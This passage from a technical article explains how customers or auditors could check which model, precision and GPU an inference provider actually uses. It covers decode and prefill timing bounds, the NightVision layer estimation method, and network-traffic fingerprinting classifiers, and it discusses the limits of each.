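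Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead. A decode step consists of hundreds of small programs called kernels, which the server's CPU starts one after another. A fast GPU finishes each kernel quickly and then waits for the next. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of kernels and replays it with a single launch. Over ten sessions, the H100's average step time fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while the L4 improved by only about 3%. This supports the explanation only in part, because the H100 was about 10 milliseconds above the bound and the replay removed 3 of them, so something else causes most of the gap.

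The overhead also makes the timings of fast chips more alike. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the 80-gigabyte A100, but Chen's results for Llama-3.1-8B work out to roughly 16 milliseconds per token on the H100 and 19 on the A100, a difference of only about 20%. The effect would probably be smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, because each kernel reads more data and the overhead makes up a smaller share of the step.

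Timing can vary even when nothing on the auditor's list has changed. Chen ran the same model and software in three fresh sessions on rented H100s and measured 14.9, 27.3 and 16.0 milliseconds without CUDA Graphs, and 11.8, 12.0 and 12.0 milliseconds with them.

Quantisation departs furthest from the formula. Storing Qwen-2.5-7B in 4 bits should cut the L4's time to about 13 milliseconds. Chen tried three software packages for running 4-bit weights:

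| Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4 | Time per token |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62.3 ms |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms |
| 4 bits, AutoAWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.2 ms |
| 4 bits, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms |

With the first package, a customer could hardly tell the compressed model from the original by its speed. The last result poses a different problem, because the 4-bit model on the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds, about the same as the 17.1 milliseconds for the 16-bit model on the H100 in Chen's main series of measurements. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth of the L4, which Chen could rent for less than a tenth of the price. This is the same coincidence as in the 70-billion-parameter example, but measured on real hardware. It depends on the software, since the H100 is faster once CUDA Graphs is on.

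Commercial serving software also leaves a lot of bandwidth unused. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025), two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of an H100's bandwidth when generating a single answer with a very small model. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports that the company's own model ran on one H100 at 185 tokens per second with vLLM and at 292 with a new engine that performs the whole decode step as a single kernel. The calculated ceiling was 470. The new engine made the endpoint 58% faster, while an H200 has only 43% more bandwidth than an H100, so an outside auditor could easily have mistaken the change for a hardware upgrade.

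### Prompt length as a second measurement

A single measured speed gives the auditor one equation with too many unknowns to solve. A customer who can choose the prompts can get a second equation by timing prefill, because prefill speed depends on a different property of the chip.

In prefill the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token of the prompt. With a prompt of thousands of tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. For a prompt of $\ell$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers and hidden dimension $d$ (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), the ideal time is about

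$$t_{\text{prefill}} \approx \frac{2N\ell + 2Ld\,\ell^2}{C}.$$

The first term is the usual two operations per parameter for each of the $\ell$ tokens. The second term is attention. Erdil counts $4Ld$ operations per new token for each token before it, and adding these up over the whole prompt gives $2Ld\,\ell^2$.

NVIDIA's specification gives a $C$ of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 SXM, but the chip reaches this only with weights that contain zeros in a particular pattern. For ordinary weights, $C$ is 1,979 trillion, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and differs only in its memory.

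Processing a 2,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 280 trillion operations. Attention adds only 5 trillion at this length, so these figures exclude it. Two H100s working in 8 bits would need about 71 milliseconds. The single H100 with the 4-bit weights has half the arithmetic capacity, and the 4-bit weights don't speed up its arithmetic because it has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point operations. The software expands the weights to 8 or 16 bits before multiplying, so the prompt would take 141 or 283 milliseconds, respectively.

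| Configuration | Decode, per token | Prefill, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits, two H100s | 10.4 ms | 71 ms |
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits, two H200s | 7.3 ms | 71 ms |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits, one H100 | 10.4 ms | 141 to 283 ms |
| 35 billion parameters, 16 bits, two H100s | 10.4 ms | 71 ms |

Decode times distinguish the H100s from the H200s, and prefill times distinguish one H100 from two. But the last row matches the first in both columns. The smaller model needs half as many operations, but it uses 16-bit arithmetic, which these chips do at half the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. A dishonest provider would have little reason to make this swap, since it saves neither memory nor time. However, someone estimating the size of an unknown model could be off by a factor of two, and more timing of this kind wouldn't reveal the error.

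The time to first token also includes network and queueing delays, but comparing prompts of different lengths cancels out the constant part of those delays. Each additional 1,000 tokens should add 35 milliseconds on the two H100s and 71 to 141 milliseconds on the single one, however far away the data centre is. Queueing time varies, so the customer has to repeat the test many times at each length, and it helps to look at the fastest answers.

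Longer prompts also slow down decode, because the model has to reread a larger KV cache at every step. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B that could accept 32,000 tokens, a prompt of that length would produce a 10.5-gigabyte cache in 16 bits. The bound would rise from 10.4 to 12.0 milliseconds on the two H100s and to 13.6 on the single one, so the two setups would again have different bounds. If the provider with the single H100 also stored the cache in 8 bits, its bound would fall to 12.0 milliseconds, matching that of the two H100s.

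### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculation so far assumes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Cohere's North Mini Code has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for any one token. At 16-bit precision, a decode step reads 6.6 gigabytes of weights and, at a context of about 8,000 tokens, another 0.5 gigabytes of cache, which takes 2.1 milliseconds on an H100. Reading just the weights of a dense model with 30 billion parameters would take 17.9 milliseconds.

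For a single request, decode time therefore depends on the active parameters and says little about the total. An auditor who knew nothing else about North Mini Code would estimate its size at about three billion parameters. The time is also more sensitive to other customers than in a dense model, because their requests may need different experts. Erdil estimates the share of expert weights that the chip reads for $b$ simultaneous requests as

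$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)^b,$$

where $s$ is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. North Mini Code uses 8 of 128, so $s$ is 16. One request reads a sixteenth of the expert weights, and 16 requests read about 64%. The formula assumes that the router picks experts independently and equally often, which is not true of models with a shared expert that processes every token.

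In prefill, the arithmetic again depends on the active parameters, but the tokens of even a short prompt together use nearly all the experts, so the chip has to read all 60 gigabytes. That takes 17.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a 500-token prompt takes only about 3. A dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would finish the same prompt in roughly 3 milliseconds, so in principle a customer could recognise a mixture-of-experts model by a prefill that is slow compared with its decode. Over the internet, varying queueing delays can easily hide a difference of 15 milliseconds.

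### Estimating the number of layers with NightVision

The method that Ellis and colleagues use to estimate the size of an unknown model, called NightVision, relies on the effect of prompt length. Once it has the hidden dimension from the token probabilities, it times prompts so long that attention takes up most of the prefill, and treats the time as

$$T \approx \beta\, L\, \ell^2 d + \alpha.$$

This is the second term of the prefill formula, with everything unknown about the system combined into two constants. The constant $\alpha$ covers fixed delays, and $\beta$ covers the chip, kernels, numerical precision and number of accelerators, among other things.

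The auditor first times several models whose layer counts and hidden dimensions are known, and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results. The auditor then times the unknown model at many prompt lengths and plots the times against $\ell^2 d$. The points should lie on a line with slope $\beta L$, so dividing the slope by $\beta$ gives the number of layers. For example, if the slope is 2.5 times that of a known model with 32 layers, the unknown model should have about 80.

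To get from layers to parameters, NightVision assumes that the model is built like Llama. With its default proportions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the formula comes to approximately

$$P \approx 13\,L\,d^2 + 2Vd.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this calculation correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. For a model built differently, it can give the wrong parameter count even if the number of layers is right.

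The test conditions were much easier than those on a commercial endpoint. Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU with no other users, sending one request at a time and generating one token of output. They used 24 prompt lengths, sent 100 requests at each length after three warm-up requests, and subtracted the time for a one-token prompt. They made each prompt by repeating a fixed passage, a method that a commercial provider's prompt cache would make unreliable.

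The error averaged about 50% for models with at least three billion parameters, but it varied widely between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated number of layers was off by about 16% and the estimated number of parameters by about 14%. For OLMo-3-7B, the layer estimate was off by about 20% and the parameter estimate by about 18%. Errors were often over 100% for models with fewer than three billion parameters, probably because attention doesn't dominate the prefill of such small models.

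Ellis and colleagues calculated the 50% figure using the true hidden dimension. When they used their own estimate of it, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. For the larger models, more timing measurements didn't noticeably reduce the error. This suggests that the error comes mainly from the formula's simplifications, so an auditor can't get rid of it by sending more requests.

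#### Moving the fit to another chip

The $\beta$ from one platform is wrong for any other, so Ellis and colleagues introduce a transfer factor. They fit a simpler line, $T \approx \gamma\, \ell^2 d + \zeta$, which leaves out the layers, once to a set of models on the reference platform and once to a set of models on the target platform. The factor is

$$k = \frac{\gamma_{\text{target}}}{\gamma_{\text{reference}}}.$$

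If the same models take twice as long on the target platform, $k$ is 2. The auditor multiplies $\beta$ by $k$ and continues as before:

$$\hat L = \frac{\text{slope of the unknown model}}{k\,\beta_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Transferring the fit between an H200 and an A100, in either direction, again gave an average error of about 50%. The transfer added little error, but a moderate loss of accuracy would be hard to detect when the error was already that large.

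The method's weakness for an auditor is that calculating $k$ requires other models on the target platform. The auditor should already know these models, and ideally they should be the same ones as on the reference platform. Otherwise a difference in their average number of layers would change $k$ and look like a difference in hardware. Some providers sell access to many open models, but the auditor has to trust that those endpoints run the advertised models on the same chips as the suspect endpoint. If the known models ran on a chip twice as fast as the suspect endpoint's, a 32-layer model at that endpoint would appear to have 64 layers. The measurement determines only the product of $\beta$ and $L$, so the auditor can separate the model from the hardware only if the calibration is right.

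#### Models that don't fit the formula

The Qwen3.5 family had a clearly different slope from the other models. Most of its layers replace ordinary attention with a version whose computation grows linearly with prompt length rather than quadratically. Only the remaining layers contribute to the $\ell^2$ term, so a formula calibrated on Llama-style models underestimates the number of layers. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model family first, but leave that for later work.

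Qwen3.5 is no longer unusual. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes Ling-3.0-flash, in which 35 of the 42 layers use linear attention and seven use full attention. For this model, the formula might give a count of about seven layers.

The method also fails when a model accepts only short prompts. By NightVision's rule, attention begins to dominate at about 31,000 tokens for a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, which accepts only 4,096. Short prompt limits also caused unusually large errors for two of IBM's Granite models. Ellis and colleagues say that the timing estimates need a calibrated serving stack, and that nobody has tested them on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters.

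### How precise a prediction can be

An auditor is given the claimed model and perhaps the chip, so they can estimate the expected inter-token time without having to discover the architecture. In *WattGPU*, Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026) tested how well this works for hardware that nobody has measured. They used published measurements of 42 dense models on eight NVIDIA server GPUs to train an ensemble of decision trees that predicts inter-token time from public specifications alone. The most important input was the time needed to read the weights once, which is the decode bound.

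To test the program on an unknown chip, they left one GPU out of the training data, compared its predicted times with the measured ones, and repeated this for each GPU. In server mode, where requests arrive at random moments, the median error was 8.5% for an unknown chip, 5.6% for an unknown language model, and 4.9% when the training data included both the chip and the model but not together.

The bandwidth formula on its own had a median error of 29.6%, but it put the GPUs in the right order slightly more reliably than the trained program did for unknown chips. It's better for predicting which of two chips should be faster than for predicting how many milliseconds either will take.

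Applying the 8.5% to the worked example shows which substitutions an auditor might notice. The claimed setup is the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits on two H100 SXMs, which has a calculated time of 10.4 milliseconds and a range of 9.6 to 11.3 milliseconds.

| What actually runs | Calculated time | Range at 8.5% | Overlaps with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 8 bits, two H100 SXMs | 1.2 ms | 1.1–1.3 ms | No |
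| 70 billion, 8 bits, two H200s | 7.3 ms | 6.7–7.9 ms | No |
| 70 billion, 8 bits, two H100 NVLs | 9.0 ms | 8.2–9.7 ms | Slightly |
| 70 billion, 4 bits, one H100 SXM | 10.4 ms | 9.6–11.3 ms | Completely |
| 70 billion, 16 bits, two H100 SXMs | 20.9 ms | 19.1–22.7 ms | No |

So the auditor could expect to notice the small model on the same chips, and probably the change from H100 to H200. The two versions of the H100 are too close to tell apart, and the auditor would need a second measurement to detect the 4-bit model on half the hardware. With the bare formula's error of 29.6%, even the ranges for the H100s (7.4 to 13.5 milliseconds) and H200s (5.1 to 9.4 milliseconds) would overlap.

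These ranges are optimistic. Half the predictions were off by more than the median error of 8.5%, and an auditor who wants to accuse a provider needs to know how large the errors are in the worst few per cent of predictions. The example also falls outside what Fadel Argerich and colleagues tested, which was 16-bit models with at most 27 billion parameters, running on one GPU. They leave quantised models, mixtures of experts and multiple GPUs for later work.

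The load in server mode was also very light. The two request rates, presumably per second, correspond to one request a minute and one every three seconds. In offline mode, where the GPU works through a large backlog of requests at full capacity, the median error for an unknown chip rose to 24.9%. That figure isn't quite comparable, because it comes from dividing the total running time by the number of tokens, which no customer would observe as a gap between tokens. It still suggests that specifications alone predict the timing of a busy GPU much less accurately than that of a lightly loaded one.

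Customers may also see no speedup from the H200 because a provider can earn far more by using the extra bandwidth to serve more people at the old speed. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* compares the two chips at equal speeds per user. When each user receives 38 tokens per second, an H100 produces 1,848 tokens per second in total and an H200 produces 3,310. The customer waits about 26 milliseconds for each token on either chip.

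## Recognising a model from the rhythm of its output

An auditor can also learn the timing from examples instead of calculating it. The auditor records the traffic of known models, much as network engineers stored histograms for known wireless devices, and finds the recordings that most resemble the suspect traffic. Recordings reflect launch overhead, streaming code and other factors that the bandwidth formula leaves out. Alhazbi and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 16 open models on their own computer and ten commercial models.

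### From packets to a label

The observer records the size and arrival time of every incoming packet that carries data. A program then slides a half-second window along the recording in steps of a tenth of a second and summarises the packets in each window with 36 numbers called features.

Some features are familiar statistics, such as the average gap between packets or the number of packets per second. Others describe the pattern of the gaps. If $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, then

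$$\text{burstiness} = \frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu}.$$

This measure is −1 when all gaps between packets are equal, about 0 when they arrive at random moments, and closer to 1 when they arrive in tight clusters with long pauses between them. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, the published averages give −0.73 at the GPU and 0.28 after the packets have crossed the internet.

Permutation entropy depends only on the order of neighbouring gaps by length. Three consecutive gaps can be ranked from shortest to longest in six ways. A stream with a repeating pattern contains a few of these orders and gets a low value, while an irregular stream contains all six about equally and gets a high one. Doubling every gap leaves the value unchanged. Another feature, the correlation between size and time, shows whether large packets tend to come with long gaps, as they do when a server collects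 several tokens before sending them.

About a third of the 36 features use packet sizes, so the method doesn't rely on timing alone.

The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. It processes 128 windows at a time, forwards and backwards, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most informative ones. At ten windows a second, one decision covers about 13 seconds of traffic. Before classification, the program rescales each sequence separately to reduce the effect of network conditions. This probably also removes some information about absolute speed, the main quantity in the bandwidth calculation.

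The network outputs a probability for each of the $K$ models it was trained on. These probabilities add up to 1, and the model with the highest probability becomes the label.

Calculating the features was necessary. When Alhazbi and colleagues gave the network raw sizes and gaps from recordings made over the internet, it memorised the training data and did poorly on the data they had held back.

### Sixteen small models on one graphics card

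The open models had one to nine billion parameters and ran on an RTX 4090, an NVIDIA graphics card for consumers. The serving software was Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which notes the time at which it creates each token. Alhazbi and colleagues first used these times directly, then measured the gaps between packets on a local network and over the internet. Here are six of the 16 models, with the average gap and its standard deviation in milliseconds:

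| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet | Internet average ÷ same-machine average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 6.4 ± 5.0 | 125 ± 187 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 5.5 | 115 ± 187 | 18.3 |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.5 ± 5.4 | 131 ± 201 | 18.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 5.4 | 115 ± 159 | 13.3 |
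| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 | 17.7 |

On the same machine, the average time between tokens ran from 2.9 to 9.9 milliseconds, and within each family the larger models were slower. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B differed by only 0.09 milliseconds, far less than the variation from one token to the next. But if that variation is random, the average over a 1,000-token answer is accurate to about 0.02 milliseconds, so a long answer could still be enough to tell them apart.

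Recordings of a model's timing are useful because the bandwidth formula can mispredict its speed. Granite 3 MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with three billion parameters, was slower than the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the formula predicted it would be one of the fastest models. The overhead of launching many small kernels may be the reason, but an auditor with a recording can recognise the model without knowing the cause.

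The same models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token on the computer's main processor, roughly ten times as long as on the graphics card. Alhazbi and colleagues reply that hardware rarely changes in production, and that one can recalibrate the signature when it does. A provider can recalibrate it, but its customers usually don't know when the hardware has changed.

The local network raised the average gaps by less than a millisecond. The standard deviations rose much more, from around 0.6 milliseconds to between 5 and 9, and exceeded the average for half of the models. The distributions still had recognisable shapes, so a few long gaps probably caused most of the increase.

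### Why the gaps grew over the internet

In the internet test, the models stayed in Qatar and the client was in Sweden. The average gap rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions such as latency, jitter, congestion and packetisation, but most of these can't explain an increase of this size.

If $a_1$ and $a_M$ are the arrival times of the first and last of $M$ packets, the average gap is

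$$\frac{a_M-a_1}{M-1}.$$

The average gap between packets depends only on when the first and last packets arrive, because the delays of the packets in between cancel out. If a model produces 300 tokens at 7 milliseconds each, the answer takes about 2.1 seconds. If the network then delays the last packet by 200 milliseconds more than the first, the average gap rises from 7 to 7.7 milliseconds. For the average to reach 124 milliseconds with one token per packet, the whole answer would have to take 37 seconds.

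Grouping explains the numbers more easily than extra delay does. If each packet holds about 18 tokens, the same two-second answer arrives in about 17 packets, with gaps of around 125 milliseconds. The gaps also grew roughly in proportion, 13-fold for Ministral 8B and 17- to 21-fold for the other 15 models, whereas extra delay would add a similar number of milliseconds to each model's gap. A buffer that waits for a certain amount of data would produce this pattern, because a slower model takes proportionally longer to fill it. If the buffer released its contents at fixed times instead, every model would have the same gap.

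This is an interpretation of the published averages, and nobody has confirmed it by counting the tokens in each packet, but the software's documentation makes it plausible. The traffic passed through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. According to Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting* page, the tunnel buffers responses by default unless the server labels them as an event stream. Ollama's own interface uses a different label, according to its *Streaming* page. In that page's example, each token travels in a line of about 90 bytes, so a typical packet of 1,400 bytes would hold around 15 tokens.

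Grouping can also remove a difference between two models. At the GPU, Ministral 8B took 37% longer per token than Mistral 7B, but in Sweden both had an average gap of 115 milliseconds.

The classifier nevertheless recognised most of the 16 models in fresh recordings made over the internet. Its F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, were mostly above 0.85, but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for closely related models from Microsoft's Phi family. Some of this success may come from the length of the models' names rather than the rhythm of their output. Ollama repeats the model's name in every line, and encryption preserves the length of a message, so a longer name makes the traffic slightly larger. A classifier that uses packet sizes could learn this difference.

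### Ten commercial models

Alhazbi and colleagues then recorded traffic from three OpenAI models, three Anthropic models and four Mistral models, using the chat pages on the companies' websites. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it in three ways.

| Test recordings | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| Another day | 85% |
| Another network (Sweden instead of Qatar) | 74% |
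| Through a VPN with an exit in Germany | 71% |

Each test used 1,000 seconds of traffic, enough for only about 75 separate 13-second stretches, so the difference between 74% and 71% could easily be due to chance. The fall from 85% is more convincing, and it matters to an auditor who records the reference endpoint in one place and the suspect endpoint in another.

In most of its errors, the classifier confused two models from the same company, such as GPT-4 with GPT-4o, or Mistral Large 2 with Mistral Nemo. Similar architectures or shared servers and software could cause this.

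Alhazbi and colleagues recorded traffic from each company's models only through that company's website, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the website's streaming code instead of the model. To measure how much streaming differs between companies, McDonald and Bar Or estimated the number of tokens in each network event on the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). They found 1 token per event for OpenAI and Mistral, and 6 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. At those rates, Anthropic's packets would be six times as far apart as OpenAI's even if both companies ran identical models at identical speeds.

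Recognising the company can't explain the whole result. A classifier that always identified the company and then guessed among its models would be right 30% of the time if each model supplied an equal share of the traffic. A score of 85% requires information that differs between models of the same company. That information could also be a streaming setting, since the number of tokens grouped into each event can vary a great deal within one company. McDonald and Bar Or estimated 17.7 tokens per event for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

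A signature recorded on a website may also not help much in checking the API that a business pays for. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common ways of deploying a model and found large differences in their traffic. OpenAI, for instance, padded packets from its web chatbot but not from its API. Since then, according to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft have started adding text of random length to streamed responses to protect users' privacy. This makes packet sizes less informative, and signatures that include packet sizes recorded before the change are probably out of date.

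An experiment would have to send several models' output through the same streaming code, or one model's output through several kinds of streaming code, to separate the model's effect on timing from the code's.

### Ten models behind the same streaming code

Pouryousef and colleagues did the first of these in September 2026. They ran ten downloadable models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, on their own server with two H100 NVL GPUs, although their title refers to cloud services. A single pipeline streamed all the answers. Each model answered 60 prompts 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 recordings. The researchers captured the packets as early as possible on their path, so internet jitter had little or no effect on the recordings.

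The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Its balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels averaged over the ten models, was 97.7% according to the abstract and 95.7% in a more detailed analysis with one recording for each combination of model and prompt. None of the test prompts in that analysis appeared in training, so the classifier couldn't succeed by remembering particular answers.

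The researchers grouped the 168 features used in this analysis into six families, then trained the classifier on each family alone and on the other five together.

| Feature family | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
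| Volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst here is a run of consecutive data packets in the same direction. Timing alone gave much better accuracy than the 10% expected from guessing, but a third of the recordings were still mislabelled, even under very favourable conditions. Leaving timing out did not change the overall accuracy.

Burst features describe both the duration of a burst and the number of bytes in it. A further analysis, using only the server's side of the traffic, separated the two and measured how many bits of information each kind of feature gives about the model. Picking out one of ten equally likely models takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. The number of bytes in bursts provided 3.02 bits and alone identified the model in 86.9% of recordings. The gaps between packets provided 1.68 bits, enough to narrow ten models down to about three, and identified the model in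 59.4%. The strongest signal was therefore how the server divided its data, and its speed was a weaker one.

#### What the burst sizes may contain

Two of the models, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, have the same architecture and number of parameters, because MegaScience is the Qwen model with further training in scientific reasoning. They should take about the same time per token on the same GPU, but the classifier still recognised 100% of the Qwen recordings and 96.7% of the MegaScience ones. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the models write, because different words and formatting produce messages of different sizes. They therefore describe the signature as belonging to the whole deployed system.

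They also noticed that the smallest burst from the server was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. They suggest that the streaming process or metadata in the server's messages could be responsible. The metadata could be the model's name, which servers that follow OpenAI's format include in every message. The ten names, as printed in the paper, have eight different lengths. The two models that the classifier confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, both have names of 20 characters.

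This may be a coincidence, and the server may have used names that differ from the printed ones. Rerunning the test with all ten models under the same name would show whether the classifier relies on the length of the name. An auditor would need to know this, because a dishonest provider would send the name of the model it advertises, and a classifier that relied on the name's length would then confirm the false claim.

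#### Different prompts and more models

The signature also depended on the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. When the researchers added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Both changes affect what the model writes, even though the model and server stay the same.

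The prompt also affects timing. In a separate test with the model held fixed, which of six kinds of task the user had set could be identified from the server's packets in 67.4% of recordings, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Timing features were the most useful group. Customers can largely avoid mistaking the prompt's effect for a difference between models by sending the same prompts with the same settings to the suspect endpoint and the reference endpoint.

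The classifier's accuracy fell only slightly as candidate models were added, from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with 20. With a simpler set of 35 features, mostly overall statistics of timing and packet size, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8% over the same range. An auditor who has only a few summary statistics should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the headline figure.

Neither study tested a classifier under a different load, or on a different accelerator, from the one it was trained on. Pouryousef and colleagues varied the wording, the temperature and the number of models, but used the same server throughout. The load on the commercial servers that Alhazbi and colleagues used presumably varied, but the researchers couldn't measure by how much. Their comparison of a graphics card with a main processor covers only average times.

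### Models that are not on the list

Both studies measure closed-set accuracy. In an open-set test, some recordings come from models missing from the training data, and the classifier should answer "none of these". That test is closer to a customer's situation, because the substitute could be a compressed version of the right model or a newly released model.

A high probability from a closed-set classifier doesn't show that the model is on the list. Suppose a classifier knows only model A, with gaps of about 20 milliseconds, and model B, with gaps of about 50. It might calculate the probability of A from the average gap $g$ as

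$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(g-35)/5}}.$$

The classifier gives a genuine recording of model A, with gaps of 20 milliseconds, a 95% probability of being A. It gives an unknown model with gaps of 10 milliseconds a probability of more than 99%, because those gaps are even further from B's. Rejecting labels with low probabilities therefore wouldn't catch this error.

The auditor has to check whether the new recording is as close to model A's recordings as those are to one another. GTID, which recognises wireless devices, made a comparison of this kind, and its recall fell when the tests included unfamiliar devices. A similar test for language models could involve training a classifier on nine of ten models, testing it on recordings of the tenth, and repeating this with each model left out in turn. The results would have to include how often the classifier rejected a known model as well as how often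 it accepted an unknown one, since every wrong rejection is a false alarm about an honest provider.

Both studies also record each model in only one deployment. GPT-4o is always recorded through OpenAI's website, and each open model always runs on the same server with the same software. A classifier can therefore succeed by recognising the website, server or software instead of the model. Researchers could test for this by recording Llama-3.1-8B at three independent hosting companies, training the classifier on two and testing it on the third. A classifier that failed this test would also reject honest providers that had chosen different serving software.

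The tests also cover a short time. Alhazbi and colleagues tested the commercial models on another day, but an auditor may want to use a signature for months, and the software between the model and the observer can change in the meantime. In April 2025, about two months after their preprint, Fernandes (2025), in *TUN-9255*, changed Cloudflare's tunnel so that one of its two connection types passes on streams in Ollama's format immediately. If buffering did cause the long gaps between Qatar and Sweden, the same models on the same graphics card could now send about one token per packet over that connection, with gaps more than ten times shorter than those in the training data.

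## Recognising the accelerator

An auditor may be sure of the model and still doubt the claim that it runs on H100s. The two classifier studies didn't test such a claim. Krupp and colleagues came closest in March 2026, by comparing local GPUs with Mistral's API.

### Two Mistral models on six GPUs

Krupp and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, which anyone can download and which Mistral also offers through its API. They ran 100 prompts ten times on each of six GPUs: three versions of the A100, two of the H100, and the H200. Every run used one GPU, 16-bit weights and batches of eight prompts. They also ran the prompts ten times through each of the API's free and paid plans, at different hours of the day.

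The free API finished the Mistral 7B prompts in 12 minutes, while the fastest GPU, the H200, took 26. But the API's answers came to only about 111,000 tokens, compared with 328,000 on the H200, so the run times alone are misleading. Dividing the average run time by the number of tokens gives a fairer comparison:

| Milliseconds per token | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| A100 PCIe | 8.8 | 12.2 |
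| A100, 40 GB | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| A100, 80 GB | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| H100 PCIe | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| H100 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral's API, free | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral's API, paid | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The local results form two clear groups, one for the A100s and one for the newer chips. For NeMo, the API's result falls in or just above the faster group. For Mistral 7B, it falls in the gap between the groups, about 0.9 milliseconds slower than the slowest H100 and 1.6 milliseconds faster than the fastest A100.

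Mistral's paid API also took almost the same time per token for NeMo and Mistral 7B, although NeMo took 27% longer on the H100 and 36% longer on the 80-gigabyte A100. Mistral therefore probably served the two models differently, perhaps with different chips, batch sizes or numbers of GPUs.

These numbers support the paper's concession about Mistral's actual hardware, but not the abstract's claim that timing reveals the GPU. Part of the case for H100s is that Mistral reports training on them and that H100- and H200-class chips dominate submissions to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The NeMo timings are consistent with H100s, but an auditor couldn't have identified the chip from the timings alone.

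### Why either chip could explain the result

The local figures come from batches of eight, where each step produces up to eight tokens, so they are shorter than the gaps between tokens that a customer would see. On the H100, 5.1 milliseconds per token means a step of about 41 milliseconds, or less if some answers ended early. The paper gives no batch size for the API. If the researchers sent one request at a time, the API's 6.5 milliseconds is roughly the gap between tokens in a single answer, and the comparison mixes two different quantities.

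A small change in batch size would be enough to move either chip's time per token into the gap. If the step time stays about the same, an 80-gigabyte A100 with ten requests in the batch would take about 6.5 milliseconds per token, and an H100 with six would take about 6.8.

Different software could have a larger effect. An H100 can read Mistral 7B's weights in about 4.3 milliseconds, and an 80-gigabyte A100 in about 7.1. Both are far below the local step times, so an A100 running a faster inference engine could beat the H100 results in the table. The ratio between the two chips' times also varies. The A100 took 59% longer than the H100 here, but only about 20% longer in Chen's measurements of a model of similar size.

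The PCIe H100 was also unexpectedly slower than the ordinary H100, by 10%. Its 94 gigabytes of memory match the H100 NVL, which has more bandwidth than the ordinary card. The reason may be its power limit, which is 400 watts instead of 700.

The server's CPU can hide an even larger difference between chips. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) reports measured memory bandwidths of 3.13 terabytes per second for the H100 and 7.4 for NVIDIA's newer GB300. At those rates, the GB300 could read Mistral 7B's weights in 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the H100. But CPU work on the GB300 systems took between 1.5 and 10.9 milliseconds per step, and the paper treats that time as a minimum for the whole step. Near the upper end of that range, the GB300 would be slower than the H100 on a model this small.

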